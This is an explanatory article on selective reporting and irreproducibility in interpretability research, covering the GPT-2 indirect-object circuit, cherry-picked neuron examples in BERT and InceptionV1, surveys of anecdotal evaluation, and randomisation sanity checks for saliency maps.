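# Selective Reporting and Irreproducibility in Interpretability and Explainable AI Research

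## What interpretability results claim and what reproducing them means

Interpretability research, also called explainable AI or XAI, tries to explain a machine-learning model's outputs or internal workings in terms people can understand. A neural network learns its abilities from data, so even its developers usually do not know how it arrives at an answer. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) lists several reasons to seek an explanation: to find faults in a model, to check it for unfairness, to justify trusting it with serious decisions, and to learn about the world from patterns in its data. An explanation is therefore a research finding, and other people should be able to reproduce it.

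GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In a much-studied finding, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported that 26 of its 144 attention heads (components that move information between words) are mainly responsible for the model completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Confirming this could mean rerunning the original code, trying new sentences of the same pattern, looking for the same mechanism in a larger model, or having a second team that has never read the paper analyze GPT-2 small and comparing the two accounts. The finding could pass one of these tests and fail another.

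### The main kinds of result

Feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. LIME, a widely used attribution method, fits a simple, readable model that approximates the complex one near a single input. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), Leventi-Peetz and Östreich gave an image classifier a photograph of a spaniel and a cat. The classifier's top answer was "cocker spaniel", and the heat map for that answer highlighted the dog's head.

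A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs a few hundred film reviews through a language model, records the activations and trains the probe to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. If the probe does well on reviews it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about sentiment. The model may not use that information, however, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats it as a distinct type of error to conclude that a network computes something because it can be read from the activations.

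Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researcher then looks at the text on which a feature is most active and names the feature, for example "words beginning with e". The name may fit badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a feature that responds to words beginning with "e" except "elephant", which has its own feature. The reconstruction also loses information. The same paper reports that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

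A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads are a circuit in this sense, and their paper is a detailed example of how researchers support such a claim.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). In the example sentence, John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A simple procedure gives the answer: find all the names so far, discard any that is duplicated, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues assigned each step to a group of heads. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads pass this on and steer later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output.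 Four other groups support or oppose this process, including one that pushes against the correct answer.

They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each candidate word before it converts scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John", and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task. The two figures need not conflict, because the 99.3% only compares the two names and ignores every other word the model might produce. Anyone who repeats the work therefore needs to know which measure the original used.

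The evidence that these heads matter comes from interventions. **Ablation** removes a component's contribution and records what happens to the output. The crude version sets the component's activations to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the usual average, so Wang and colleagues substituted the average instead. They took that average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which erases the information about who is duplicated and leaves the grammatical information in place. They then ablated everything outside the circuit, among the attention heads, and measured what the circuit achieved alone. Writing *F(M)* for the average logit difference of the full model and *F(C)* for that of the circuit:

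|*F(M)* − *F(C)*| = 0.46, or 13% of 3.56

The circuit retains 87% of the model's performance. This is a measure of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's actual computation.

**Activation patching** replaces activations with others from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with a question about landmarks:

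1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one component with the saved ones.
3. Record how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English statements about the location of a building, so a large shift suggests that the patched component handles the landmark's identity. Patching between these prompts doesn't reveal components that handle only what they share. The results also depend on the direction of patching. Inserting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while inserting clean activations into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting only one has no effect, so a researcher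 who tests only for necessity may miss both.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any set of heads is removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues thus published their claim with a substantial reservation, which a fair retest has to take into account.

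### Four ways a result can repeat

| What should come out the same | What changes | Example from the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The computation | Nothing, except perhaps the computer | The original code and data give 87% again |
| The explanation | The random seed or the sample of inputs | A fresh sample of sentences leads to the same heads |
| The claim | The model or the type of data | A larger model, or less uniform text, shows the same mechanism |
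| The conclusion | The analyst, who chooses metrics and methods afresh | A second team describes the same mechanism |

An explanation can be doubtful even when the computation behind it repeats almost perfectly, and exact repetition on other hardware would not expose the problem. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich ran their already trained classifier on different processors, and the probabilities for the spaniel photograph agreed to about four decimal places. But the heat map for the classifier's second answer, "toy poodle", centred on empty space near the paws, and the one for "Persian cat" highlighted the same paws. When they cut out the paws, "Persian cat" rose from sixteenth place to second, and its heat map shifted towards the cat's head.

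The same gap exists for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes to the input data or the settings can produce very different circuits. Wang and colleagues checked the claim in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of these heads attended to the two names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt can lead to different interpretations, so two analysts may reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

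Researchers use "reproducing" and "replicating" inconsistently. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces one usage to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, for whom "reproducing" meant running the same software on the same data and "replicating" meant writing new software from the published description. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, had adopted the reverse. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) credits the same association with definitions that match Claerbout's. It also sorts 101 papers on reproducibility into eight topics, including how to choose between two models and how to label data consistently.

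From here on, **reproduction** means obtaining the reported result again with the original data and code, and **replication** means testing the same claim again with new code, data or models. This is close to the usage in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which uses "replicability" only for studies that each obtain their own data. In the table, repeating the computation is reproduction, and the other rows are forms of replication. Where the difference between those forms matters, the text specifies what changed.

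### Why explanations are hard to check

Checking an image classifier's predictions is simple in principle, because its accuracy is the share of unseen photographs for which its answer matches the label. No such label exists for the reason behind an answer. Allen and colleagues note that researchers seldom validate interpretations in practice, since doing so is much harder than validating predictions. They add that when a second method explains an already trained model, the model may misrepresent the data and the explanation may also misrepresent the model.

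Researchers can build a network whose correct explanation is known by writing a short program and compiling it into the network's weights, then test whether an interpretability method recovers the program. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that methods that succeed on small artificial models may not work on the models people actually use. They find that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation of an ordinary trained network from a merely plausible one, and they say the field has commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

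Published explanations by human experts can be an unreliable substitute for a known answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs its own experiments on circuit components, and scored its explanations against expert accounts of six circuits. One account described a head in another small language model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. On 150 passages of general text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Disagreement with the experts was therefore poor evidence that the agent was wrong. Agreement was also hard to interpret, because the language model behind the agent showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one task.

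The remaining evidence is indirect, chiefly whether an explanation predicts something new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting duplicates, a sentence in which both names occur twice should confuse it. They inserted "Mary had a good day" into the example, and across sentences of this type the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that duplicate detection plays a role, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. It is much weaker evidence that these particular 26 heads are the right ones. A smaller circuit scored at least as well on faithfulness, which is an instance of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit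 the available evidence equally well.

### What the word "crisis" asserts

Machine learning took the phrase "reproducibility crisis" from other sciences, and by 2022 Leventi-Peetz and Östreich were writing about the field's own crisis as a familiar idea. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how questionable research practices in psychology and the social sciences produced widespread false positives. Those fields responded with larger samples and with preregistration, the publication of an analysis plan in advance. The paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the many tests involved, found regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures.

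To say that interpretability has a reproducibility crisis is to claim that a large share of its published findings would fail a fair retest, and that the field's normal way of working is responsible. Some bad results would not be enough, since every science has them. Supporting the first part of the claim requires a failure rate, which independent researchers could measure by retesting findings selected by a rule fixed beforehand and counting the successes as well as the failures. A collection of striking failures cannot supply this rate, because people have more reason to retest results they already doubt. Researchers have attempted such counts for machine learning in general, and one tried to reimplement 255 papers, but a performance figure is easier to check than an explanation.

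The second part requires knowing why findings fail, and the causes vary considerably. If an explanation changes with the random seed, researchers can repeat the analysis and report the spread, but repetition won't fix a probe result that has no bearing on what the network computes. A failed replication also doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. The National Academies point out that it may reveal a previously unknown source of variation, and that the outcome is often a matter of degree. If the heads in GPT-2 medium turn out to work differently from those in GPT-2 small, that is evidence against a general claim about language models, but not against a claim about GPT-2 small alone.

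## How selected examples mislead

A trained network contains thousands of things a researcher could explain, but a paper has room for only a few. Someone who has inspected several thousand neurons will naturally print the ones that are easiest to understand. Each printed example may be accurate, but readers can't tell whether it is typical unless they know how many cases the researcher looked at before choosing.

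### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a network has 4,000 neurons, none of which has a simple meaning. A researcher looks at the images that activate each neuron most strongly. By coincidence, 1% of the neurons seem to respond to something recognisable, such as wheels or faces. The researcher then has 40 neurons (4,000 × 0.01) to show as examples, which is more than most papers need.

Now suppose that 90% of the neurons in another network really do have a simple meaning. A figure showing its six best neurons would look much like a figure showing the six best from the first network, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about which kind of network it came from. Six neurons chosen at random would distinguish the two. The chance that all six look meaningful is 0.9⁶, or 53%, in the network with many meaningful neurons, and 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, in the network with none.

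A small random sample still leaves a good deal of uncertainty. If the researcher draws 20 neurons at random and none looks meaningful, the true rate *p* could be well above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a sample of 20 would come up empty only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 14%, or about 560 of the 4,000 neurons. Researchers would have to sample about 300 neurons and find none that look meaningful to lower that bound to 1%. If 1% of neurons look meaningful, a random sample of 20 contains none of them 82% of the time, so a random sample and a page of chosen examples from the same network will usually give opposite impressions.

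Each additional choice the researcher has increases the number of coincidences. If the researcher can illustrate each neuron with any of four image collections, and each collection independently has a 1% chance of showing an apparent pattern, then 3.9% of the neurons will show a pattern in at least one collection. This raises the number of printable neurons from 40 to about 158.

Authors choose which tasks and models to study, which units (neurons, features, heads or circuits) to show, and which inputs to show for each unit. Disclosing one of these choices doesn't disclose the others. For example, a paper can cover every neuron in a layer and still show only the ten most favourable images for each.

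Selecting which outputs to show can make saliency maps misleading too. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich printed the map for "cocker spaniel" along with misplaced maps for the classifier's other answers. If they had printed only the "cocker spaniel" map, the method would have looked reliable.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers often guess what a neuron does from its top-activating examples. They run a large set of inputs through the network and read the ten or so that activate the neuron most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether such guesses still hold on a different dataset. BERT is a language model whose final layer produces 768 numbers for a marker token. These numbers serve as a summary of the whole sentence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each one as the activation of one neuron.

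They used four datasets containing 624,712 sentences in total. One was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from English Wikipedia. The other three gave conflicting accounts of the neuron they numbered 221:

| Dataset | Sentences | What neuron 221's top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs, from a question-and-answer website | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| QNLI, Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | They open with a date and report an event |
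| Toronto BookCorpus, from online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions could have reported a neuron for song titles and shown convincing evidence for it. Ten sentences are 0.006% of that dataset, and they don't show how the neuron responds to the rest. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, neuron 221 was not special, and many other neurons behaved the same way.

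To check this beyond one example, they chose neurons at random and collected the ten top-activating sentences for each. They did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of neurons. There was no reason to expect these to mean anything. For comparison, they also drew sets of ten sentences at random. For each set, two annotators recorded any property that at least three of the sentences shared. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

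Both annotators found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 20 of 25 neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%), so top-activating sentences do have something in common. But both also found a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions (82%). A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and it yielded a pattern about as often as a single neuron did, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has its own function. The patterns also changed with the data, and the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

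We can replace the invented 1% in the arithmetic above with the 14%, though this figure is rough because it comes from 29 sets. At that rate, someone who looked through all 768 neurons would find apparent patterns for about 100 of them even if each neuron's ten sentences were drawn at random.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why selected examples can mislead. First, BERT assigns similar numbers to similar sentences, so the sentences that score highest in any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic, whether or not the direction encodes that topic. Second, the datasets occupy different regions of the space of possible sentences, so each supplies different neighbours. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's numbers alone. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another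 reported 40 patterns for 25 directions.

The evidence for the first cause is the weakest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between a direction's top sentences and a single neighbourhood averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference was statistically significant over all the data, but not at the usual 5% level in two of the four datasets. The conflicting patterns remained when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of the Quora questions, which suggests that a few odd sentences dominating every list don't fully explain them, although one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons.

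Some of BERT's neurons do have a stable association with particular words, but a list of ten top sentences is a bad way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues also sorted each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each band. In 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, as activation increased in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in about 1.7% of pairs in one dataset, and in almost none across all four. The annotation covered only the final layer of one model, with an informal look at two earlier layers, so the 80% and 82% figures should not be assumed to hold for other networks.

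### Chosen circuits in an image classifier

Researchers have argued longer over the choice of units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that neural networks consist of understandable features, that the connections between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One circuit detects curves. Another has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which later join in neurons that respond to both. In a third, a neuron detects cars from windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this information over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

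Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, objected that a network contains a vast number of possible subnetworks and that Olah's group had presented a chosen few as coherent circuits without correcting for the number they had examined. He thought their accounts were good hypotheses, but that the group had used chosen examples in place of a rigorous test. He also worried that if researchers judge methods by their best results, they will develop methods that work well in the best case and neglect the average and worst cases.

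Casper made a similar point about an earlier paper on feature visualization, a technique that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The published images were much clearer than those he found by browsing a public collection. His comparison is only suggestive, because his images came from a deep layer of a different network, Inception-v4.

A correction for multiple testing requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With 4,000 tests and the usual 5% limit on false positives, the simplest method requires each result to have a probability of at most 0.05/4,000, or 1 in 80,000, of arising by chance. The dead-salmon brain scan lacked this correction, which was easy to add because each test already had a probability. A picture of a circuit has no such probability, and to calculate one, researchers would need to know how often an arbitrary subnetwork looks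 like a curve detector. They could estimate this with random examples and blinded judges, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for sentences.

Olah and colleagues had been open about many of these limits. They called their three claims "deliberately speculative" and their examples illustrative. They warned that the essay might give "an overly rosy picture", and then described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They conceded that their evidence for similar features in different networks was anecdotal. The introduction to the essay's series, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, describes the whole series as "early stage exploratory research". They argued that qualitative work of this kind can be valuable, and gave the discovery of cells under the microscope as an example.

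This answers only part of Casper's objection. Chosen examples can show that understandable circuits exist, which may be enough for an exploratory essay. But Olah and colleagues also wrote that, after thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, they believed understandable ones were typical. Chosen examples can't support that claim, because it is about how common such neurons are. Another article in the series avoided selection in part of the network by covering every neuron in InceptionV1's first five layers. However, early layers mostly handle simple things such as edges and curves, so a complete survey of them is weak evidence about later layers.

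### What further tests can repair

Selection distorts only the evidence the researcher used to make the selection. If a researcher picks a neuron because its top images contain curves, those images are weak evidence that it detects curves, but its response to a newly drawn curve is a fair test. Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors. Besides top-activating images and feature visualization, they drew artificial curves, rotated photographs to see whether one neuron started responding as another stopped, read the detection procedure from the connections leading into the neurons, and examined which later neurons used the output. They also set the connections by hand to carry out the same procedure, and found that the result behaved much like the original.

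In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then studied ten of these neurons in detail. They pointed out that the images that activate a neuron most strongly can be unrepresentative, because the neuron may also respond more weakly to something else. For one neuron, 3b:379, they therefore divided the range of activations into bands and drew the same number of images at random from each. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images without a curve.

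His labels matched the activations well. The neuron activated strongly on clear curves at its preferred angle and more weakly on curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Many of the top images showed clocks, so a reader who saw only those images might have concluded that the neuron detected clocks. Visualizing which parts of the images excited the neuron showed that it was responding to their curved edges.

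The random sample also showed that the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Its strong responses are so rare that they are invisible on a graph of all its activations, yet a top-ten list would have shown only those. Cammarata and colleagues argued that frequency alone was the wrong measure, so they also weighted each activation level by its size. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, because their visualizations often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the blind labels because the team was looking for curves when they interpreted the visualizations.

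Drawn curves were a more independent check. They let the researchers vary angle, curvature and colour separately, and the best of them activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. The neurons largely ignored colour and brightness, as the hypothesis predicted, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature could alter their response by several standard deviations. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the group later reconstructed the detection procedure from the network's weights as a separate, readable network.

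Casper accepted that the detailed work on curves left little doubt about how those neurons operate. The case for these ten neurons no longer depends on a few attractive pictures, so his objection about selected units is much weaker for them. It still applies to circuits without comparable follow-up.

### Choosing the task

Casper also objected to the tasks that researchers choose. He argued that curve detection is simple, and so are the tasks in much of the research on language models, such as indirect object identification, where a person can guess a solution before looking inside the network. He noted that the papers he criticised did not explain how their tasks were chosen. If a team tries ten tasks and writes up the one with a tidy circuit, the same selection problem arises as with neurons, and readers are even less likely to learn about the other nine. A related practice, X-hacking,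 is to choose among trained models based on the explanations they give.

Cammarata and colleagues explained why they chose curve detectors. Curve detectors are a modest step from edge detectors, which most researchers already accept. Artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons lie only a few layers from the input, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the image. These are good reasons for choosing a test case, but they are also reasons to expect curve neurons to be easier to explain than most. Even so, the work took months, when the team had expected it to take a week.

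Leaving out units that are hard to interpret can also distort an account of the ones that are easy to interpret. Gorton (2024) re-examined InceptionV1's early layers with sparse autoencoders and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. This supports the broad idea that the network contains understandable features, but a survey restricted to neurons that make sense on their own would have missed part of how the network represents those features.

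### How often authors rely on examples alone

It is hard to measure how often published examples are unrepresentative, because readers can't check this when a paper omits how many examples were examined. It is easier to count how often papers offer only examples as evidence. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 361 after removing workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method.

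In about 103 of the 312 papers (33%), the only evidence for the explanations was anecdotal, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Measurements of some property of the explanations appeared in 58% of the papers. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the field where people would use the explanations. A paper can contain both measurements and a user study, so these categories overlap.

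The 33% is best read as the share of papers that gave readers nothing to check the authors' chosen examples against, not as a rate of cherry-picking. Some of those authors may have shown typical examples, and some argued that their models were readable by design and needed no separate test. Nauta and colleagues also read only the main text of each paper, so they would have missed measurements in an appendix. But a paper with measurements can still contain badly chosen pictures. The count also leaves out publications such as *Zoom In*, which appeared in the online journal *Distill* and not at one of the twelve conferences.

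From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, the share with measurements rose slightly, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. An earlier review by Nunes and Jannach, which Nauta and colleagues cite, covered 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 and found that only 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples. The difference between the two reviews may come partly from the choice of conferences.

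In 73 of the 312 papers, the authors measured exactly one property, most often coherence, which is agreement with what people already know or believe. A high coherence score or a well-chosen picture can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful to the model. Nauta and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation may accurately describe a model that reasons badly. Authors who discard such explanations may therefore be discarding accurate ones.

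In a more recent and much larger count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database of academic literature. Of these, 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation involving people. The researchers read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 contained a study with human participants, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

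That figure is probably much too low. The published search terms include "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", and the search would miss any paper that mentions its human participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%, but the share was 22% among the conference papers in the earlier review. The more informative result is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers (46%) contained no human evaluation, even though their abstracts used terms that suggested one. Because Suh and colleagues did not count papers that rely on examples alone, their work can't show whether the 33% has changed since 2020.

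Human studies can suffer from selection too. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations in which participants compared the authors' explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Some studies had only two or three expert participants, and 13 of the 128 did not report how many people took part. Favourable results from such studies add little evidence beyond that of a favourable example.

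### When chosen examples are legitimate

A clear example is often the best way to explain what a method produces, and it doesn't need to be chosen at random. The author should tell readers that the example was chosen for clarity and, where possible, give them access to the other results. Readers of the work on InceptionV1, for example, could look up other neurons in OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of feature visualizations and top-activating images for several networks.

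A single example can be enough to refute a general claim. One neuron that responds to both cats and cars disproves the idea that every neuron has one meaning, however many neurons the researcher searched to find it. The researcher must still check the example itself, because a long search also turns up coincidences. Olah and colleagues checked their cat and car neuron by generating images that activated it. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a feature that cats and cars share.

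Chosen examples are also a normal source of hypotheses. The researcher should then report how many units or tasks they inspected, why they chose this one and how many similar candidates failed, and should test the hypothesis on evidence they did not use to choose the example. If a unit appears to have a meaning, that evidence should include inputs from other datasets and inputs that activate the unit only moderately. Bolukbasi and colleagues did much of this. They presented neuron 221 as a chosen example and backed it up with randomly selected neurons and blinded annotators.

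Showing that a result is typical requires reporting either every case or a random sample, including how many cases didn't fit. One proposed remedy for selective reporting is to require random sampling, but this would not reveal that a pattern appears in every example for the wrong reason. For example, a saliency map can follow the outlines in a photograph regardless of what the network has learned.

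## Explanations that appear in untrained networks

In a random-network baseline, a researcher applies an explanation method to both a trained network and a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the two sets of explanations are similar, they can't depend much on what the trained network learned. This comparison can expose a saliency method that merely traces outlines, for example. Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible explanations of random networks, though for different reasons.

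### Randomising an image classifier

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this comparison on several widely used methods. Their largest network was Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, working from the layers nearest the output towards the image, and drew a new map after each stage. In a separate experiment, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

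Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on the labels in the training data. They shuffled the labels of two smaller image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. They give the example of medical scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

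To compare two maps, they ranked the pixels by importance and measured how well the rankings agreed. They did this both with and without the signs of the scores, because a pixel can count for or against an answer. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and another image-processing measure, which compares the directions of their edges.

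| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how much the answer's score would change if the pixel changed slightly | The map changed (pass) |
| GradCAM | By how strongly features in the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, respond to that region | The map changed (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network | The map hardly changed (fail) |
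| Guided GradCAM | It multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation scores | The map hardly changed (fail) |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | They multiply a gradient, or an average of several, by the pixel's value | The map looked similar, but the signs changed (mixed) |

The mixed result shows that visual inspection can be unreliable. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. But when the pixel rankings took account of sign, the agreement between the rankings before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Training on shuffled labels gave similar results, with guided backpropagation still marking most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

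### Why some methods trace edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps. Because a bird's edges lie on the bird, a reader may mistake a map that highlights them for an explanation of why the network classified the image as "bird".

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can produce an explanation that resembles the image even when the network is untrained. If the gradient is random noise, the product is a noisy copy of the image. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so the product is also zero there, and the digit stands out regardless of what the network has learned.

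For the gradient itself, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer. It slides a 3 × 3 filter *w* over the image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest to give an output *l*. For a pixel away from the border, the gradient is

∂*l*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ *a*ᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ *w*ₖₘ, with *k* and *m* running from −1 to 1

Here *a* is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is negative. In an evenly coloured area, all nine values of *a* around a pixel are the same, so neighbouring pixels receive the same score. Near an edge, some values are 1 and others 0, so the score differs and the edge appears in the map even when the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that something similar may happen in deeper networks. For guided backpropagation, they cited theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that the method partly reconstructs the input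 image.

### Objections to the saliency test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images used to test it. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. An untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, which is also the right thing to highlight for a trained network, so even a perfect method could produce similar maps for both. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem, because many show a single object in the centre.

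Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network's maps should highlight different parts of the image from an untrained network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete ones. In another, they placed two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. An untrained network's maps highlighted both photographs, but the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the test on these tasks.

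This evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights entirely. It doesn't show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where a user might get nearly the same map from a working classifier and a randomised one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they object that a careful version of the test is too easy to pass, and so gives no reason to prefer one of these two methods over the other.

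Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the similarity measure. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that outputs fresh noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in networks of this kind do resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to that.

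They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layers placed on top can respond to it either, so the lake should remain blank. Strong activations from below also tend to remain influential. The paper's theorem implies that when one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights above them are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In some architectures, connections also bypass the randomised layer, and the network's output changes little.

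Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map marked as most important and measuring how far the network's score for its answer fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. Several members of the team had helped invent LRP. The team acknowledges that the blurring test also has faults, because it uses unnatural images and the result depends on how the researcher alters them. Their mathematical argument about noise doesn't rely on this comparison.

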